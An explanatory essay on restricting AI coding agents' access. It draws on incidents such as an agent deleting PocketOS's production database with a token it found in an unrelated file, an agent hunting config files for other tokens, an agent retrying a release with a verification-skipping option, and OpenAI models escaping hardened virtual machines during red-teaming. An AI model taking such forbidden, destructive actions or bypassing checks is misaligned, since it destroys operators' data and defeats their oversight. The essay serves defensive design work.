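Having a separate test environment did not protect the production data of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened in April 2026. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal version of the company's system, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the production database.

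Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

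Railway's software enforced its permissions correctly, since the token did allow the deletion. The mistake was how much access the token gave. Crane blames Railway for not letting customers limit what a token can do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the token creation process made the broadest type the easiest to choose. Both writers agree that the token could do far more than the job required. A designer therefore has to look up what a credential permits, because it may allow more than its intended purpose suggests.

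The agent also wasn't supposed to use that token. To withhold a credential, an organisation has to keep it out of every file the agent can read. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

A rule can also be too broad. Many Claude Code users, for example, allow it to run any Python script, and a script can run other commands. Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules of this kind, but Anthropic concedes that its list of them will inevitably be incomplete. Even a rule that allows only "npm test" can be too broad, because that command runs whatever the project's files define as the test, and a coding agent can usually edit those files.

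Rules that forbid actions may match only certain ways of writing a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can, in one configuration, run commands in forms that the rules don't match. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete a database blocks every way of deleting it, whereas a list of forbidden commands would have to cover each one.

Separation can also fail because of an ordinary configuration fault. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same database. Someone experimenting with the copy could have damaged the original's data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

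An organisation can look for such faults by logging in as the agent and trying the forbidden action on something disposable. If the agent is not supposed to delete production records, a tester can create a dummy record in production and try to delete it with the agent's account. This test is better evidence than a settings page, though it covers only the routes the tester thinks to try. It is worth repeating whenever the permissions or tools change.

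Railway has since made its deletions reversible for 48 hours. Its website already worked this way, but a command sent directly by a program used to delete a volume immediately. An undo period helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. PocketOS noticed the same day, so 48 hours would have been long enough, but it probably wouldn't be for an archive that people open once a year.

### Training models without live internet access

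OpenAI has cut off its most advanced models' internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. According to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026), the models now work with a stored version of the web. In the engineers' terms this is substitution, because a model that changes or attacks a stored website does not damage the real one.

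The hazard is gone only if the model has no way to reach the real internet, and OpenAI had trouble achieving that. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers with extra protection), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

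This kind of offline environment therefore still relies on a passive barrier, which can have holes. The company can test the barrier and repair the holes it finds, but testing can't prove that none are left. A more capable model may also find a hole that earlier models missed, so the company has to repeat the tests as its models improve.

OpenAI has added safeguards in case the barrier fails. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A 35-second halt could cut short an attack that takes hours, but it would be too slow for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect the problem and give the order.

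The restriction covers training and evaluation, when a model may not have finished safety training. Customers often want released models to browse live websites or use online services, and giving a model that access brings the hazard back. Whoever deploys the model then has to decide again what it can reach.

### Removing dangerous material from a model's training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less capable of harm, instead of limiting what it can reach. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

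Removing examples of attacks from the training had a measurable effect, but the hazard is still there. Even without that material, the new model scores about two and a half times as high as its predecessor. This is likely because hacking draws on general programming skills, which the rest of the training still teaches.

Moonshot had a good reason to try changing the model itself. K3.1 Pro is open-weight, so anybody can download and run it. The company can't control which tools or credentials those people give the model, while a change to the model is present in every copy they download. But this protection isn't permanent, because a determined user could train the model further on attack material.

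An organisation that uses the model for its own work can run it in a program with no network access. The model then cannot directly attack another company's computers, however well it scores on a hacking test. It could still write an attack for a person to use, so this restriction protects against an agent's own actions much better than against deliberate misuse.

### What restrictions cost

Most restrictions make an agent less useful. An agent with no access to production can't repair a fault there, and it may not be able to reproduce one that appears only with real customers' data. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. With a read-only copy of the live data, like Replit's, an agent can still diagnose a fault for a person to repair.

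People also bypass restrictions that interfere with their work. An engineer fixing an urgent fault may give the agent her own password, which probably gives it far more access than its own account did. A very tight restriction can then leave the agent with more access than a moderate one would. It makes sense to start by removing access that the agent never uses, since nobody has a reason to restore it.

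Agents can also work around obstacles. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips verification. An organisation that relies on such a check has to make sure the agent can't bypass it.

Restrictions can also move a hazard somewhere else, which is why Hendershot evaluates a design separately for each hazard. Car air bags, for example, protected people in serious collisions, but early versions sometimes injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in milder ones. Letting owners disarm the air bag eliminated that hazard but left them less protected in a serious collision. Later air bags inflated with less energy, which reduced the risk of air bag injuries while still protecting people in serious collisions.

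Suppose the agent's account on the file server can delete files in only two shared folders, and the administrator removes even that permission. The agent now writes deletion commands for her to run, and she pastes them in unread. The agent can't delete anything itself, but its commands run through her account, which can erase the whole server, so the worst case is worse than before. She may also have lost a safeguard, because an automatic check on the agent's actions doesn't cover commands she runs in another window.

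The database toolmaker Prisma's software blocks the most destructive commands from an agent it has detected until a person consents. This safeguard does not work if a person pastes in the same command, because the software has no agent to detect. Prisma argues that better warnings are not enough and that the catastrophic action should be impossible to start. The company is promoting a product built on that idea, but the argument is sound as long as the tool leaves no other route to the same action.

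The administrator could avoid the problem by giving the agent a narrow tool instead of no tool. For example, the tool might move files from the two shared folders to a holding folder that the agent can't empty. The agent could then do most of the job, and she would have little reason to paste in its commands. For the few commands she still has to run, she could use an account limited to the same folders.

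Separate test systems can also replace one hazard with another. If a company fills its test database with real customer records, it protects the originals from deletion but creates a second copy that somebody could steal. Invented records avoid this risk, but tests that use them may miss some faults.

### Questions for a designer

Hendershot observes that engineers too often accept a hazard and immediately look for ways to control it. An organisation does the same when it starts by asking who should approve an agent's actions. Hendershot gives five questions to ask in order, and they work for agents with little change. Suppose a company wants an agent to deal with faults in its online shop.

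1. Can the agent do the job without the dangerous access? If its job is to find the cause of a fault, it needs to read error logs and perhaps a copy of the orders. It doesn't need to change orders, issue refunds or email customers, so the company can withhold those tools.

2. If the agent needs some dangerous access, how small can the company make it? An agent that corrects wrong delivery addresses could have permission to change that one field, in 20 orders a day, with a credential that expires after each job. The company should then log in as the agent and check that it can't do more.

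3. Do these restrictions create new hazards or make old ones worse? The designer can ask the staff what they would do if the agent couldn't finish an urgent repair. If they would lend it a manager's password, the company needs an approved way to get such repairs done.

4. What passive, active and procedural safeguards does the remaining hazard need? A wrong address can still send a parcel to a stranger. The company could keep the old addresses where the agent can't alter them, have a program compare each new address with the customer's message, and ask a person to approve changes to expensive orders.

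5. Where else could the same problem occur? After a pipe burst at a chemical plant, Hendershot's investigators found that the same reaction could happen in other equipment, and most of the changes they made were far from the pipe. A company that discovers one token with too much access should likewise check all the others.
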